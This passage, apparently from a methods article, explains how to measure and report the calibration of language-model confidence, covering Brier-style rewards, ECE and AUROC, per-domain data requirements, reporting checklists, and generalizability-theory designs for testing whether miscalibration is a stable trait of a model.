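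Training provides an even better argument for a single score, because an algorithm that improves a model by trial and error needs one reward to maximise. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives the model one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

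The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the answer's true chance of being right, and the first term grows as that chance rises. If the chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 95% earns about 0.24. The reward therefore favors both better answers and accurate confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026), a newer training method, builds on the same reward.

ECE would be a poor training target. The model in the pooling example already has an ECE of zero, so training it to lower ECE would not teach it to distinguish the harder questions from the easier ones.

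A report can give a single score and still show its parts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure calibration, discrimination and the Brier score separately, then use only the Brier score in their overall rating. They advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their application. They also leave safety out of the overall rating, because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. An organisation has much the same reason to distrust an average if its model's confident errors all fall in one subject.

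### More detail needs more data

Splitting the results by subject solves the pooling problem only if each part contains enough answers. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how far results can be split, using 33 models and 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with 250 in each of six subject groups. It measured discrimination (AUROC), not the signed gap.

On average across the models, confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied subjects such as law and medicine (0.75) and worst in formal reasoning and natural science (both about 0.66). When Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, the applied subjects came first every time.

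Individual models' profiles were much less reliable. Cacioli split the questions into random halves and compared each model's pattern across the six groups in one half with its pattern in the other. The typical correlation was 0.16, while the models' overall AUROCs correlated at 0.87 between halves.

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it is hard to estimate for good models, which give few wrong answers. A typical combination of model and subject group had 20 errors, and some had only two. GLM-5's confidence appeared unusually informative in the humanities, but that estimate was based on three errors.

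The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with test length. It roughly estimates that raising the reliability of a typical profile to 0.8 would take about 11 times as many questions, or around 2,700 per subject group. Only three of the six groups have that many in all of MMLU.

The signed gap needs less data because every answer contributes to it. With 250 questions and 20 errors, sampling error is only about three points either way. A test this size could therefore show that a model is overconfident by ten points in law, but it couldn't reliably compare how well the model's confidence discriminates in law and in physics.

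### What a report should include

At a minimum, a calibration report should give the signed gap and AUROC separately for easy and hard questions in each domain, with uncertainty intervals. Researchers should set the difficulty levels without using the tested model's results, because otherwise chance alone can produce a hard-easy effect. If a domain has too few errors for a useful AUROC, it is better to combine domains for that measure.

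Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, give another example of why to report discrimination alongside ECE. On 842 questions, after recalibration, the stated confidence of small Qwen models had a lower ECE than agreement between repeated answers (0.033 against 0.068). But stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147).

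The report should also give the spread of the signed gap across several prompts. The seven confidence requests that Xia and colleagues used would make a convenient starting set. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and through a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between these three formats were only −0.07 to 0.25, partly because 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate. Still, a report based on one format would not show how weakly the formats agree.

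Researchers should report the share of answers without readable confidence separately for each prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that one paraphrase left almost none of Mistral-7B's scores readable on three of five datasets, although 60% to 70% were readable on average across prompts. Filling in the missing values can be worse than leaving them out. In the first version of the Atlas, the software found no number in 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers and recorded each as 50%. The model's AUROC came out at 0.53, close to chance, which Cacioli described as a distinct kind of failure. The AUROC was 0.80 on the 518 usable answers.

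One line of such a report, with invented numbers, might read:

> On 400 hard law questions, the signed gap was +9 points (95% interval +5 to +13), and it ranged from +3 to +14 across seven prompts. AUROC was 0.68, and confidence was unreadable in 2% of answers.

Finally, readers need the full protocol. Kim and Kang provide a checklist for studies that compare verbalized confidence with token confidence. Below, "ECE shift" is the average change in the difference between the two readings' ECEs.

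| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Prompt and settings that produced the answer | After the full prompt, answers generated there had token confidence 19 points higher than answers from another prompt |
| Whether the score and the grade both refer to the model's own answer | After the full prompt, scoring the dataset's reference answer instead lowered token confidence by 46 points |
| Full text before the answer when reading token confidence | ECE shift of 0.287 |
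| Method of combining token probabilities | ECE shift of 0.054 to 0.060 |
| Rule for marking answers right, and the answer format | ECE shift of 0.181 after the bare question, but 0.005 after the full prompt |
| A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE | ECE depends on accuracy as well as on confidence |
| Method of estimating ECE, with its bins | ECE shift of at most 0.027 |
| Intervals for the comparison | Five of 13 apparent reversals in AUROC could be noise |
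| Source and exact wording of any answer supplied to the model | Stated confidence differed by 11 points between two correct forms of an answer |

Most of the list applies to any calibration study, but two items apply only to token confidence. The marking rule also affects the signed gap, because requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average. The checklist doesn't cover unreadable answers or the spread across prompts, so a report needs both lists.

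The protocol should carry a version number as well, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends for reported incident rates.

### Measuring how trait-like miscalibration is

A single study could measure how much of the variation in miscalibration belongs to the model. Every model would answer the same questions from several domains, under the same set of prompts, and researchers would compute a signed gap for each combination. They could then write the gap for model $m$, prompt $p$ and domain $d$ as a sum:

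$$G_{mpd} = \mu + M_m + P_p + D_d + (MP)_{mp} + (MD)_{md} + (PD)_{pd} + E_{mpd}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap over the whole study, and the other terms are departures from it. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much each term varies.

| Term | What a large variance would mean |
|---|---|
| Model ($M$) | Some models are more overconfident than others across the board |
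| Prompt ($P$) | Certain wordings raise or lower every model's gap |
| Domain ($D$) | Every model is more overconfident in certain domains |
| Model × prompt ($MP$) | Models react differently to the same wording |
| Model × domain ($MD$) | Each model has its own pattern across domains |
| Prompt × domain ($PD$) | The effect of a wording depends on the domain |
| Remainder ($E$) | Three-way combinations and sampling noise |

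Splitting each domain into easy and hard questions would add difficulty as a factor. Without this split, a large domain term could just mean that some domains are harder.

To find out whether models keep the same ranking, researchers would compare the model variance with the terms that can reorder models. For a test that averages over $n_p$ prompts and $n_d$ domains, the reliability of the ranking is

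$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MP}/n_p + \sigma^2_{MD}/n_d + \sigma^2_E/(n_p n_d)}.$$

A value near 1 means that another set of prompts and domains would rank the models nearly the same way. The coefficient omits the prompt and domain terms because they shift all models together. These terms do affect the size of a model's gap, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this method, recommends a stricter coefficient that includes them when the level of a score matters.

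Variances alone can't show whether models are consistently overconfident or underconfident. If every model were overconfident by exactly 20 points in every condition, all the variances would be zero, even though the bias would be perfectly stable. Researchers therefore need to report $\mu$ and check whether each model's average gap is large compared with its spread across conditions.

Figures from Bhattacharyya and colleagues allow a small version of the calculation, without domains. They asked 12 models to rate their confidence, their ability to do a task, and the effort it would take, then converted each rating into an estimate of success. On the standard tasks, the average gap was +11 points. The model accounts for about a third of the variance, the question for about 45%, and their interaction and noise together for about a fifth. The ranking of the models has a reliability of 0.62 with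 one question and 0.83 with all three.

These shares probably overstate the effect of wording, since a question about effort is not a paraphrase of a question about confidence. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires all prompts in such a study to measure the same thing, and these three probably don't. The 45% is also very uncertain because it comes from only three questions.

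One task isn't enough for the calculation, however large the differences between models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short texts to their authors' ages and genders, and called stated confidence a "per-model trait". The signed gap ran from −27 points for Claude Fable 5 to +65 for DeepSeek V4. But average confidence varied only from 64% to 88%, while accuracy varied from 23% to 94%, so most of the difference in the gap came from how well the models matched those three texts. The models could rank quite differently on another task.

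Asking more questions doesn't make up for testing too few prompt wordings. Suppose a model's signed gap has a standard deviation of five points across reasonable wordings. A test with one wording then leaves the model's average gap uncertain by about ten points either way, even with a million questions. With seven wordings, the uncertainty falls to about four points.

The full design would take 168,000 answers, from ten models given seven prompts in six domains, with 200 easy and 200 hard questions in each domain. Messing recommends starting with a small pilot to find out which factors matter, then putting most of the budget into those. The pilot has to measure confidence itself, because the important factors depend on what a study measures. In Messing's examples, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in estimates of accuracy on MMLU, while the choice of AI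 judge was the largest factor in safety ratings.

The results would also show how much detail a calibration report needs. If the model-by-prompt and model-by-domain variances were small, one signed gap per model, measured under a fixed protocol, would be enough to compare models. If they were large, buyers would need results for the prompt and domain they plan to use.
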